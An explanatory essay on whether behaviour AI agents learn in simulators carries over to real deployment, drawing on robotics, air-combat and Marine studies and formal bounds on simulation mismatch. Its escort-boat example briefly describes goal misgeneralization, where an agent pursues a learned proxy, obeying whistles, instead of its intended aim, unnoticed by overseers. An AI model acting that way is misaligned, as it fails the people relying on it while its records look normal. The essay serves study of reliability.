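# Does Behaviour Learned in a Simulator Carry Over to Deployment? AI Agents Trained Alongside Humans

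## What carrying over means for an agent trained in a simulator

An AI agent is a learned system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Some agents fly simulated fighter aircraft, some move robot arms, and some handle customers' flight bookings. Many learn in a simulator, a computed world where mistakes do no damage and time can run faster than in the real world. They often share that world with people, who act as their teammates or opponents, correct them, or give them orders. Deployment follows, when the agent starts its real task. The people around it then tend to rely on it as they would on a trained colleague, expecting it to make decisions the way it did in training.

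Researchers disagree about how far behaviour learned in a simulator should carry over to deployment. On one view, training carries over for AI agents much as it does for a human pilot who has practised in a flight simulator. On another, behaviour fails by default once conditions change. A third view holds that behaviour carries over within the range of conditions that training covered, which trainers can widen through methods such as domain randomization (varying the simulator's settings during training). The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the phrase "carry over", which can refer to an agent's score, its habits or its purpose, any of which can carry over without the others.

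### Agent, policy, reward and simulator

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the simplest kind as a function π that maps each state *s* of the world to an action π(*s*). Other policies give each action a probability and choose one at random according to those probabilities. Policies are usually neural networks, which Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, found in three-quarters of the studies they reviewed. The network takes in numbers that describe the situation and outputs numbers that represent an action. Each node passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, usually after some further transformation, and training adjusts the weights.

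Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the trainers' formula computes from what happened, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximize is the expected total, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The trainers try to express what they want in the reward formula, and they write it before seeing what behaviour it will produce.

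*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines simulation as approximating both how the world changes from one state to the next after an action and what the sensors report in each state. The survey puts human behaviour in the first category, along with friction and batteries, but it needs a separate category when an agent trains alongside people.

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters. The agents learned by self-play, fighting copies of themselves in a purpose-built simulator. Each agent has separate policies for attacking, getting behind an enemy and fleeing, and a "commander" policy that picks among them. The agents won 80 per cent of their ten-against-ten fights with software opponents. The group then linked them to VR-Forces, a tactical simulator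 that defence organisations use, where people in a mock cockpit fly with the agents or against them.

So these agents first meet people after their training is over. The physics can change at the same time, because in one of the two ways of connecting the agents to VR-Forces, the agent sends only its chosen action and VR-Forces computes how the aircraft moves. Selmonaj and colleagues report no win rate against people, and the 80 per cent figure is not a substitute for one.

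### Four ways of training alongside people

The most direct approach is to put live people in the simulator as teammates or opponents while the agent learns. *CREW* (2024) presents a platform where several people and several AI policies share a task in real time. The obstacle is the amount of human time this takes. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained fighter agents for 500,000 steps, with each agent holding an action for about five seconds. The computers simulated these roughly 700 hours of flight in under seven hours. A pilot who flew as the opponent throughout would have needed the full 700 hours for one training run.

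DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group ran into the same limit. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the group wrote that it would ideally train agents while they interact with humans, but it used a second learned agent in the human's place. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it brought people back in a more limited role. People interacted with agents in a simulated 3D world, annotators marked where the agents progressed or regressed, and a network trained to predict those marks supplied the reward for further training. The resulting agents reached 93 per cent of the human success rate.

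Recorded human behaviour is easier to collect, because the people never have to interact with the agent. Dantas and colleagues took 30 simulator flights by a Brazilian Air Force pilot, all of the same attack manoeuvre from the same starting point, and trained networks to output the pilot's commands. A known weakness of this method, called behaviour cloning, is that an error takes the network into situations the recordings do not contain, where it makes more errors. Suppose the network errs with probability ε at each of *T* steps, and after one error it incurs a penalty of up to 1 per step for the rest of the run. An error at step *t* then adds a penalty of up to *T* − *t*, and the expected total is up to about ε*T*²/2. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the general bound, which is of order *T*²ε, so doubling the length of the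 run quadruples the possible penalty.

People who watch the agent and correct it can supply what the recordings lack, which is the right action in situations the agent reached through its own mistakes. Methods differ in who decides when to step in and in how much they rely on the correction being good. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method that penalises the agent when a human takeover begins, whether or not the correction is a good one. This caution is sensible, because in a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), where eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. An agent trained this way learns from what people do when a robot has stalled in front of them, and they may not be acting at their best.

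The last arrangement uses software models of people, and it is the only one that runs at full computer speed. In its extreme form, self-play, a copy of the agent takes the human role. Other designers try to make the models more like people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives its software partners human-like limits and tests agents with partners they have not met before. Those partners are also software, so a study with human players is still needed to test whether the agents' behaviour carries over to real people.

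### The escort boat

Take an invented case. An uncrewed boat escorts a crewed ship through coastal waters. The setting is close to current practice: a US Navy carrier strike group first took an uncrewed boat along in October 2026, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

The boat trains in a simulator where human captains steer the ship from consoles. It earns a point for every second between 200 and 400 metres from the ship, and loses many points for coming closer than 100 metres. Its inputs are a radar track of the ship and sound from a microphone that picks up whistles. *Rule 34* of the international collision regulations requires a power-driven vessel to signal its manoeuvres to vessels in sight, with one short blast for a turn to starboard and two for a turn to port. The captains in the simulator always sound the signal before they touch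 the wheel. Because a ship takes time to swing, the whistle reaches the boat well before the radar track bends. By the end of training, the boat turns smoothly when it hears the whistle, with seconds to spare, and its scores are excellent.

Then it goes to sea with captains who sometimes turn without a sound.

Moving an agent from a simulator to deployment does not in itself change its weights, and a policy with fixed weights responds to the same input in the same way in both settings. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point in its account of agents built on language models: the policy enters the real world unmodified, and performance drops because the two worlds differ. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the same input gives the same probabilities but not necessarily the same action. If an agent has memory, its input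 includes recent history. Unless a deployed agent is still learning, which changes its weights, it starts to behave differently only because its inputs have changed.

A network trained in a simulator also computes actions for inputs that never came up in training, and training did not check those actions. Gross and colleagues trained several networks on one expert's choices and used formal verification to confirm that they acted identically in every state they could reach. The networks still differed in which input features they relied on. When the environment changed, a combination of them could do better than a single one, so they must have stopped acting alike.

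Two escort boats could match in the same way. One responds only to the whistle, while the other also responds to a bend in the radar track when there is no whistle. With captains who always whistle, nobody could tell the boats apart. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem more widely in machine-learning models, where arbitrary training choices that don't affect test scores can have large effects in a new setting.

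### Where the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference, in kind or frequency, between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in deployment. Experimenters produce it on purpose. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test suite for robot arms, changes the conditions of a task, keeps the goal and success test the same, and measures performance again. The timing of a change matters as well as its content. One robot policy succeeded in 56.7 per cent of attempts when the receiving object was in a new position from the start, and in 29.2 per cent when it moved during the attempt.

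Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected total reward in the two worlds, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A policy that is robust to the differences between the worlds can have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large, so behaviour learned in a crude simulator can still transfer well.

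Shift has five sources for an agent that trains alongside people.

Simulators simplify physics such as contact, friction and wear. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops under load, so that the motor delivers less force than it did in simulation. A similar problem for the boat might be weed on the hull.

Many simulators model a sensor by adding simple random noise to a perfect measurement, but real sensor noise varies with motion, temperature and surface. Rain clutters the boat's radar, and wind drowns out the whistle. When that happens, the agent receives the same input whether or not a captain signalled.

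Simulated humans usually follow preset patterns with a few simple reactions, which a policy can learn to exploit. More sophisticated simulations can also be unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in a customer-service test that normally uses a language model for that role. They found that the simulated customers were too cooperative and too uniform, which inflated the agents' success rates. The escort boat shows that putting real people in the simulator does not solve the problem either if they differ, in who they are or in their mood, from the people the boat will meet at sea.

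Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the mix of situations in training, so a weakness in a rare situation barely lowers that average and can persist. If half of the boat's work moves to crowded harbours, which made up a hundredth of its training, its score may fall even though it responds to each situation as it did in training.

*Cues that the world is real.* Simulated radio links are nearly perfect, and simulated episodes can begin with objects at exact positions and speeds that would be impossible to arrange in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues list these as engineering mismatches, but an agent could also use them, directly or through traces they leave in its inputs, to tell a simulator from the sea. An agent trained only in the simulator has seen only the simulated version of each cue, so its training doesn't show how it would respond to the real one. An agent also trained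 on real data could have learned to act differently in each setting.

The sources of failure need to be separated because they need different fixes. *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the machine to isolate errors in the physics, comparing sensor readings in matched situations to isolate errors in sensing, and sorting failures by condition to find gaps in the training mix. None of these methods works well for people. A captain reacts to what the boat does, so nobody can replay the captain's half of an encounter against a boat that behaves differently.

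### Score, decision pattern and aim

An agent's score, decision pattern and aim might each persist from training to deployment. The score is how well the agent does by some measure, such as total reward or the share of tasks completed. The decision pattern is how it regularly responds to a given kind of situation. The aim is the outcome it actually acts to bring about, which may differ from the one its trainers intended.

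Experiments often measure only a score or only a decision pattern. Dantas and colleagues judged their reinforcement-learning agents mainly by reward, which is a score. They judged their imitation of the pilot by how well it matched his commands, which is a decision pattern. The best network accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the commands, but that figure does not measure whether the attack would have hit its target.

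A learned decision pattern can carry over even when the success rate does not. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested robot policies that did very well on the standard tasks. When the object they were supposed to pick up was removed, the robots still went through the original grasping motion, and when it was moved, they reached for its usual place. The paper notes that this does not prove memorization. Changes made during the task lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points across 17 policies. The whistle-only boat fails in the same way, because it holds its course until it hears a signal, as it did in training, while the ship turns silently towards it.

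The reverse also happens when the other boat, the one that falls back on radar, works beside a silent captain in a wide channel. It detects the turn late, slows down, lets the ship cross ahead and takes up station on the far side. It stays within the 200-to-400-metre band throughout, so it loses no points, but the captain had learned to expect it to turn with the ship and now has it on the wrong side. Silent and signalled turns were always different inputs to the network, but the captain regards both as turns, so from the captain's point of view the boat's decision pattern has changed even though its weights have not. Equal scores do not guarantee equal decisions because, as Gross and colleagues note, one objective can have several optimal policies that take different actions.

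An agent can keep pursuing the same aim while performing much worse. Liu and colleagues report tests in which language-model agents received requests in Chinese instead of English. The agents often understood the request and chose the right software tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese when the tool accepted only English. The error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5 and from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. As far as behaviour can reveal an aim, these agents were still trying to do what the user had asked.

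Loss of the aim is harder to spot. Suppose a ferry passes and sounds one short blast. The whistle-only boat turns to starboard, as skilfully as ever, and leaves its ship. Its decision pattern is intact but no longer keeps it with the ship. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In the simulator, obeying whistles always kept the boat with its ship, and the same may be true at sea for some time. If every captain signals in the first month and no ferry comes near, the boat's scores and turns will look as they did in training, and nobody could tell from the log whether it was trying to obey whistles or to stay with its ship.

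## The case that agents carry training over as human operators do

A simulator log does not reveal the aims of a young naval officer any more than those of an AI agent. A navy still lets the officer stand watch at sea after observing enough good decisions in exercises. On the most optimistic view in this dispute, an AI agent that has done as well in the same exercises deserves much the same treatment.

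*How to Train Your AI Soldier Robots* (Hamilton, 2020) explains the reasoning behind this view. Hamilton, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, wrote it in response to a call for ideas from a national commission on AI. He expects military robots' behaviour to come from experience, much of it simulated, rather than from a programmer's detailed design. Their software will have to learn from its mistakes in virtual testbeds and, where feasible, in realistic field tests. He admits that "training" may seem a strange word for this, but argues that conventional training is only human learning in a controlled environment. People learn best when training is as realistic as possible, and he sees "no reason to expect machines to be any different".

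Hamilton's main example is a few hundred underwater robots swimming up a river on a mission. An enemy spots them and attacks. Communications are poor, and a mid-level commander, probably one of the robots, has to decide whether to retreat. In an effective force, he writes, decision-makers at every level have a good idea of how the others will act even when they cannot talk. Soldiers get much of that knowledge from training together, and Hamilton thinks robots and the people around them will need to get it the same way. The robots' decision pattern has to carry over here, because knowing their average score gives little help to a human commander who has lost contact with them.

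Hamilton concedes that the learned patterns, which he calls "personalities", may be "positively dangerous" in situations other than those they evolved for. He sees no reason to rule out "artificial mental illness", and thinks it unlikely that any human will fully understand such a personality or predict everything the robot does. His remedy is more training, with robot units operating continuously on test ranges and being retrained as threats and missions change, though he does not guarantee that this will succeed.

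### From trained people to trained agents

So the essay claims that realism helps machines as it helps people. It stops short of claiming that a realistically trained machine is as dependable as a realistically trained person. To get that far takes an argument like this:

1. Employers are right to trust people with a real task after those people have trained for it in a good simulator.
2. The agent has practised the same task, in the same simulator, with the same people.
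3. Such practice prepares an agent for the real task about as well as it prepares a person.
4. So the people who work with the agent should trust it about as much as they would trust a person with the same training.

Many studies have examined how well simulator training works for human pilots. But even where it works very well, it is only part of the reason for trusting the pilot. A human trainee who practised with the captains who always whistle before they turn would also come to expect the whistle, as a convenient habit. She would still react to a ship swinging silently towards her, because she knew what a collision was before she began training. Everything the escort boat's network computes about ships comes from the simulator, so the same sessions could leave it with the whistle as its only rule for reacting to a turning ship.

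This objection is weaker against an agent built on a language model, which has already learned patterns from a great deal of human writing, including some about collisions. The comparison with a human trainee is more plausible for such an agent than for a network that began with random weights, though the agent may not use this background at the right moment.

The closest Hamilton's essay comes to defending premise 3 is his remark that both people and machines do better after realistic training than after crude training. That comparison may well be true, but it leaves open how much of either one's training carries over to the real task. People and networks may also need different parts of the simulation to be realistic. A captain at a console knows that the whistle is a recording and makes allowances when the real one is faint or comes from an odd direction, but the network has never had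 another whistle to compare it with.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how the training is set up, and some designers have tried to make it true. In *This is my robot*, Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) propose that a robot should join a Marine infantry unit as a new graduate of infantry school does, with only basic skills. Its software would then train with its own Marine in a "serious game", a video game built for training. At first the Marine would steer the robot's avatar to learn what the machine can do. Later one person would play the Marine and another the robot, to give the software examples to copy. Finally the Marine and the software would each play their own part, and the Marine would reward or penalise what the software did. The software would keep learning after real missions, but only with the Marine's approval and after demonstrating any new behaviour in the game.

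This training is about as close as a machine could come to a recruit's apprenticeship. If an agent completed it and then behaved in the field as it had in the game, the argument from human training would have real support.

### What an agent has over a person

Defenders of the view can go further, because in some respects an agent looks like a better trainee than any human, most obviously in how much it practises. Nilsson (2025), in *AI on wings*, a slide presentation by the head of advanced programmes at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, describes the training of Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German company Helsing. Helsing produced a new version every week. Each took three to four days to train and drew on about 30 years of virtual flying, gathered by many instances of the agent in parallel. Saab has since gained access to a much larger computer for its own agents. According to AIN's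 *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), it can run a one-hour flight test a billion times, equivalent to about 114,000 years of flying, in the period that used to allow 1,200 runs.

But live pilots cannot keep pace with training at that speed. A defender can cite an agent's enormous amount of practice or its practice with the people it will work beside, but these are mostly different hours. The extra hours also help only with the situations they include. A billion runs with captains who whistle would make the boat extremely good at responding to whistles, but would not prepare it for captains who signal in other ways.

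An agent doesn't get tired or frightened, which is an advantage on a long watch. Its fixed weights are the same in the tenth hour of a mission as in the first. But an agent that learned by imitating people may have learned from people who were tired or frightened at the time, in which case it can reproduce the effects of tiredness or fear on their behaviour.

Hamilton stresses the advantage of copying. An air force has to train every pilot separately, but it could in theory load what one very experienced robot has learned into any number of others. Centaur's training shows that many instances can also contribute experience to a single new version, which no group of human pilots can do. But copies also share faults. If one whistle-only boat misses a silent turn, a whole fleet of them will miss it, whereas a few of twenty human helmsmen would probably have seen it through the window. Hamilton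 worries about this uniformity and suggests keeping a library of different personalities, which developers could produce by training software for the same mission in somewhat different testbeds.

Finally, people's skills fade without practice, but an agent keeps what it has learned as long as its weights stay fixed. Hamilton, however, wants robots to keep training as conditions change. Further training changes the weights, and it can improve one response while unintentionally spoiling another. If there were a new version of Centaur every week, a pilot who had learned what to expect from one version would soon be flying with a different one. An operator who wants an agent to keep up with the enemy therefore has to accept that it may lose some of what it learned, and has to test it again after each update.

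An agent doesn't tire, can be copied and has a fixed memory, all of which make it more likely to respond to a familiar input as it did in training. This consistency is very useful to a commander, and no one can promise as much of a person. But the response learned in training may not be a good one in a new situation.

### Who learns when people and agents share a simulator

Armed forces and their suppliers already act on parts of this view. Saab unveiled what it calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy in November 2026. Felstead (2026), in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents*, describes a repeating loop in which the company develops agents around a defined operational need, trains them in detailed simulations, challenges them in demanding and degraded conditions, and builds up evidence before testing them in aircraft. Saab has flown its agents on its Gripen E fighter, so it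 isn't relying only on the analogy with human training. AIN reports that Saab's Peter Nilsson told journalists the agents were ready for operational deployment, and that the only hold-up was the customer's ability to absorb them.

The agents in this academy certainly learn, but it is much less clear how much they learn from people. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes them as accumulating millions of simulated flight hours while the system evaluates their actions against defined objectives, which is reinforcement learning. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026), which draws on Saab's press material, describes them as "designed to learn, adapt and collaborate with pilots". A reader might take this to mean that agent and pilot improve together in the same session. Felstead says that the academy refines tactics and behaviours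 in close cooperation with "warfighters", who could be flying with the agents, reviewing recordings or helping to set the objectives. In any of these roles, pilots can have been present for only a small fraction of the millions of simulated hours.

The Centaur project shows one way human judgement can reach an agent from outside. Nilsson describes how Saab put each weekly version into a test environment such as its Gripen simulator, evaluated it, and shared the findings with Helsing. A human trainee who makes a mistake in front of an instructor can learn from it on the spot, but an agent in this kind of arrangement learns from a test only if somebody notices the lesson and changes the next round of training to include it.

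In the American programmes, the people are the learners. The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed jets, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside its crewed fighters, and in June 2025 it activated an Experimental Operations Unit to work out how. Abordo (2025) writes in *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* that the unit will use realistic simulations to refine the "non-materiel" side of employing the aircraft, meaning how people use them rather than the equipment itself. The unit also plans live flights to verify the simulation results, which suggests that the Air Force does not assume they will carry over.

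The unit has since flown one of the designs, the YFQ-44A, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes the unit's commander as saying "we are learning by doing", where "we" refers to the operators, who were working out procedures and first tactics. It also mentions a tight feedback loop between operators and the staff who buy the aircraft. Operators' experience might reach the software that way, but the account does not describe an agent that learns from the flights. The programme is still moving quickly. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that the uncrewed jets set off for their first large exercise in December 2026, when the Air Force had already ordered production batches.

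The US Navy has put pilots and uncrewed aircraft together in its Joint Simulation Environment, a set of cockpit simulators under domed screens. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes a demonstration, held to develop tactics, in which F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to direct several simulated uncrewed aircraft while fighting simulated threats. Pilots can fly more sorties in the simulator in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. NAVAIR does not report any learning by the simulated aircraft.

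None of these programmes is a documented case of premise 2, in which the agent learns its task alongside the people it will serve with. The American sessions are closer to another of Hamilton's ideas, that the AI troops will have to train their commanders. Pilots who have spent a week with an uncrewed wingman know better what to ask of it. That knowledge is useful only if the real aircraft behaves as the simulated one did, so these sessions assume carry-over and cannot be evidence for it.

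### Forty Marines and a hidden driver

One experiment appears to test the argument on real people and a real robot. Yurkovich and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wanted to know whether Marines would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. They recruited 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Nineteen played a game in which they believed they were training the robot's behaviour. The other 21 played a similar game to learn what an off-the-shelf robot could do.

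Each Marine then sent a small ground robot to reconnoitre a courtyard and clear a room.

While the robot worked, the Marine counted blocks on a screen and could glance at the robot's camera feed. The counting stood in for a squad leader's other duties. The researchers treated fewer glances as a sign of greater trust. They also timed the glances, measured how much worse the Marine counted, and gave a trust questionnaire afterwards.

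The study found no clear difference between the groups on most measures. The Marines who believed they had trained the robot glanced at it 37.2 times on average, and the others 36.6 times. Their questionnaire scores were 4.79 and 4.96, respectively, on a scale where 7 was best. Before the task, 12 of the 19 "trainers" (63 per cent) chose to let the robot run autonomously instead of steering it by remote control, compared with 9 of the 21 others (43 per cent). The p-value was 0.167, so chance could easily account for that gap. The only significant difference was that the trainers spent about 28 per cent longer on the game.

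Bad weather cut the experiment short, and the groups were so small that the result is weak evidence in either direction. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in choice runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the off-the-shelf robot to about 50 in favour of the trained one. The experiment might well have missed a large effect of training on people's willingness to use a robot.

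The study does not show that an agent's training carries over, because the robot was not autonomous and had learned nothing. A researcher was driving it out of sight. For the Marines who thought they had trained it, the driver had watched them play and imitated their habits, and the team staged a fake download of the game data to make the training seem real. For the others, the driver followed one fixed script. Any resemblance between behaviour in the game and in the courtyard therefore came from the driver.

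The deception was reasonable for a study of trust, which Yurkovich and colleagues define, following earlier work, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Marines can hold that attitude towards software that doesn't exist, and the Marines in this study gave the supposed agent middling ratings. A larger study with a strong positive result would have shown that people trust agents they have trained, but not whether that trust was deserved. That depends on how a learned policy behaves outside the game, and the courtyard test didn't use one. The researchers had hoped to build one eventually. When they reviewed the literature in 2020, they found machine-learned agents that had been moved from simulation to the real world, but none that had been trained interactively by its own user.

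## The case that trained behaviour fails in new conditions by default

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it earned reward in the simulator, but it doesn't check whether the action would earn reward at sea. When an agent does well in conditions it never trained in, the rule it learned happens to suit them too. Sceptics about carry-over can accept that some agents will succeed this way, but they argue that a good record in the simulator is weak evidence about new conditions, so users should expect trouble there until somebody has tested the agent in them.

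Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), from Harvard and the US Army War College, make this argument about military agents in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They list "poor reliability in unfamiliar environments" among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They use "brittleness" for the often rapid loss of performance outside the training data, including after changes that a person would expect not to matter. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

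In another, less obvious scenario, developers train a system on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each test. The adjustments can fit the system so closely to Europe that it gets worse in the tropics, even though its training data included the tropics. These scenarios are illustrations from a position paper that offers no measurements. An enemy can also produce unfamiliar inputs on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) found that minute changes to the input could make a simulated commander's choices vary widely.

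### Equally good policies that part ways

When captains always whistle, the boat that relies only on whistles scores as well as the one that also watches the radar, so training based only on scores cannot reliably select the better boat. It produces one or the other for reasons unrelated to how well each would perform at sea, and the two may even pursue different aims.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* separates this problem from ordinary mismatch between training and deployment. The researchers found that changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights) could make equally good models diverge on tests built to probe them. Mismatch alone would not explain this, because it would make models trained in the same way go wrong in the same way. More detailed physics would not help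 the escort boat here, because the simulator lacks a silent turn. The models in the study made single predictions, for example from medical images, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

Robot experiments provide more direct evidence. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a four-legged robot, one trained in 8,192 differently configured copies of the simulator and one in 128. The two performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained in fewer copies was less stable and earned much less reward. The policies differed because one had trained in a narrower range of simulated conditions, not by chance, yet their simulator scores did not show the difference.

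The group also worked with a robot arm and a model race car. The arm solved its task in simulation, but the real arm often failed to grip the cube after finding and approaching it. The car parked accurately in simulation but often overshot in reality. Both kept some of what they had learned but lost the part that depended on friction and contact.

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, changed the task but not the physics. They trained agents to direct a fleet of firefighting aircraft by choosing a tactic for each aircraft every ten minutes of simulated time. One agent trained on a forgiving scenario (Palisades) and another on a demanding one (Pyrenees). The researchers then tested both agents on the same 1,000 fires in each scenario, along with random tactics and a rule that always gave each type of aircraft the same job. The table gives the percentage of fires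 contained.

| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 98.1 | 6.2 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| Fixed rule | 87.4 | 7.5 |
| Random tactics | 87.9 | 5.5 |

Most of the fall from 98.1 to 6.2 per cent comes from the Pyrenees fires being harder to contain, since even the agent trained there contained few of them. Comparing the agents with random tactics is more informative. The Palisades agent was clearly better than random in its own scenario but had no measurable advantage in the Pyrenees. The Pyrenees agent kept most of its advantage when it moved to the easier scenario, so failure was not the default in that direction. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the Palisades agent learned little because random tactics usually succeed there. If they are right, a buyer should worry more about a very high score in an easy simulator than about a middling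 score in a hard one.

In a further test, the group trained another Pyrenees agent on fires that always started at the same point, then varied the starting point within an area of only four square kilometres. The agent's average effectiveness fell from 0.927 to −0.069, on a scale where a contained fire scores close to 1 and an escaped one scores below 0. It still did better than random tactics, which scored −0.122, but worse than the agent that had trained on varied starting points.

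Training can also go wrong in a simulator that is accurate on average. *Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that learn from supply-chain records. These simulators tend to be accurate for common actions but inaccurate for rare, risky ones, which have few examples in the records. The policy compares predicted rewards, so a small error can reverse the order of two actions and change the decision.

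A reversal of that kind can change the agent's decisions while barely lowering its score. If each prediction for a single decision is off by at most 1 point, the wrong choice scores at most 2 points less than the best one. The score falls sharply when the simulator greatly overestimates the value of an action and training then steers the policy towards it.

### How small mismatches build up

A simulated run and a real one tend to diverge over time even if the simulator has no large errors. Suppose that in some state the simulator gives the next wave an equal chance of pushing the boat's bow to port or starboard, while at sea the chances are 51 and 49 per cent. The probabilities overlap by 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99, so two runs in that state can use the same random numbers in a way that gives them the same next state with probability 0.99.

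Suppose the same policy runs in both worlds from the same start, with an overlap of at least 0.99 in every state. While the runs match, the agent receives the same inputs and takes the same action, so the next step also matches with probability at least 0.99. The chance of a match at all 100 steps is therefore at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is the most that the mismatch figure alone can guarantee. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a closely related general result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities (0.02 for the wave), then the probabilities of where the agent will be after *t* steps overlap by at least (1 − δ/2)ᵗ.

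A boat that acts once a second takes 100 steps in less than two minutes. A four-hour watch has 14,400 steps, and the guaranteed chance of a full match over that length is practically zero. Guaranteeing a 90 per cent chance would require a mismatch per step of about seven in a million, which no simulator of weather and people is likely to achieve.

Many of the differences will be harmless, however. The bow swings to port instead of starboard, and the boat straightens up. What users want to know is how much reward the mismatch can cost, and the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, puts a ceiling on that. It makes these assumptions:

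- The two worlds have the same states and actions, and the same policy runs in both.
- The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and both worlds discount later rewards by the same factor γ.
- In every state, the next-state probabilities differ by at most δ in total, and the expected rewards differ by at most ρ.

If V is the expected discounted reward in the real world and V̂ the expected discounted reward in the simulator, then from any starting state

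|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(2(1 − γ)²).

The square appears because a mismatch can arise at any step and then affect every later reward. For a run of *T* steps without discounting, the ceiling is ρ*T* + δ*T*(*T* − 1)/4. With correct rewards (ρ = 0), δ = 0.02 and *T* = 100, that comes to 49.5 out of a possible 100 points.

Lobel and Parr show that this formula overcounts, because it treats a run that has already left the simulated path as if it could leave again. Their replacement is *T* − (1 − ρ)(2/δ)(1 − (1 − δ/2)ᵀ), which gives 36.6 points for the same numbers. A simple worst case reaches that limit. In the simulator, the agent stays in a state that gives one point at every step. In the real world, each step has a 1 per cent chance of moving it to a state that gives no points and has no exit, as if the boat lost its ship for good. The agent's expected total is then 63.4 points instead of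 100.

Developers normally deploy the policy that did best in the simulator. A corollary shows that this policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real world by at most twice the ceiling. But δ has to hold in every state, including those where people in operation act differently from people in the simulator. A single state in which the simulator and the real world have nothing in common raises δ to its maximum of 2. The ceiling is then almost the whole score, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee.

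### When an imitator leaves the expert's path

The lemma applies to a fixed policy in a changed world, but an imitator's mistakes can compound even if the world stays the same. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic upper bound on the resulting loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the result as a bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the imitator's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. Over *T* steps, the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100. If errors did not compound, the expected number of errors would be *T*ε, or 1.

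No policy can make more than a hundred errors in a hundred steps, so for these numbers the theorem excludes nothing. An imitator can do this badly. Suppose it always chooses wrongly at the first step, never gets back to a state that the expert visited, and errs at each of the other 99 steps. A test on the expert's recordings would find an error rate of 1 per cent, since only the first choice would be wrong. If the imitator instead has a 1 per cent chance of making its first mistake at each step, and errs at every step after that mistake, the expected number of errors is about 37.

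Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human expert drove laps, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. Training it on more laps did not reduce how often it fell off, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

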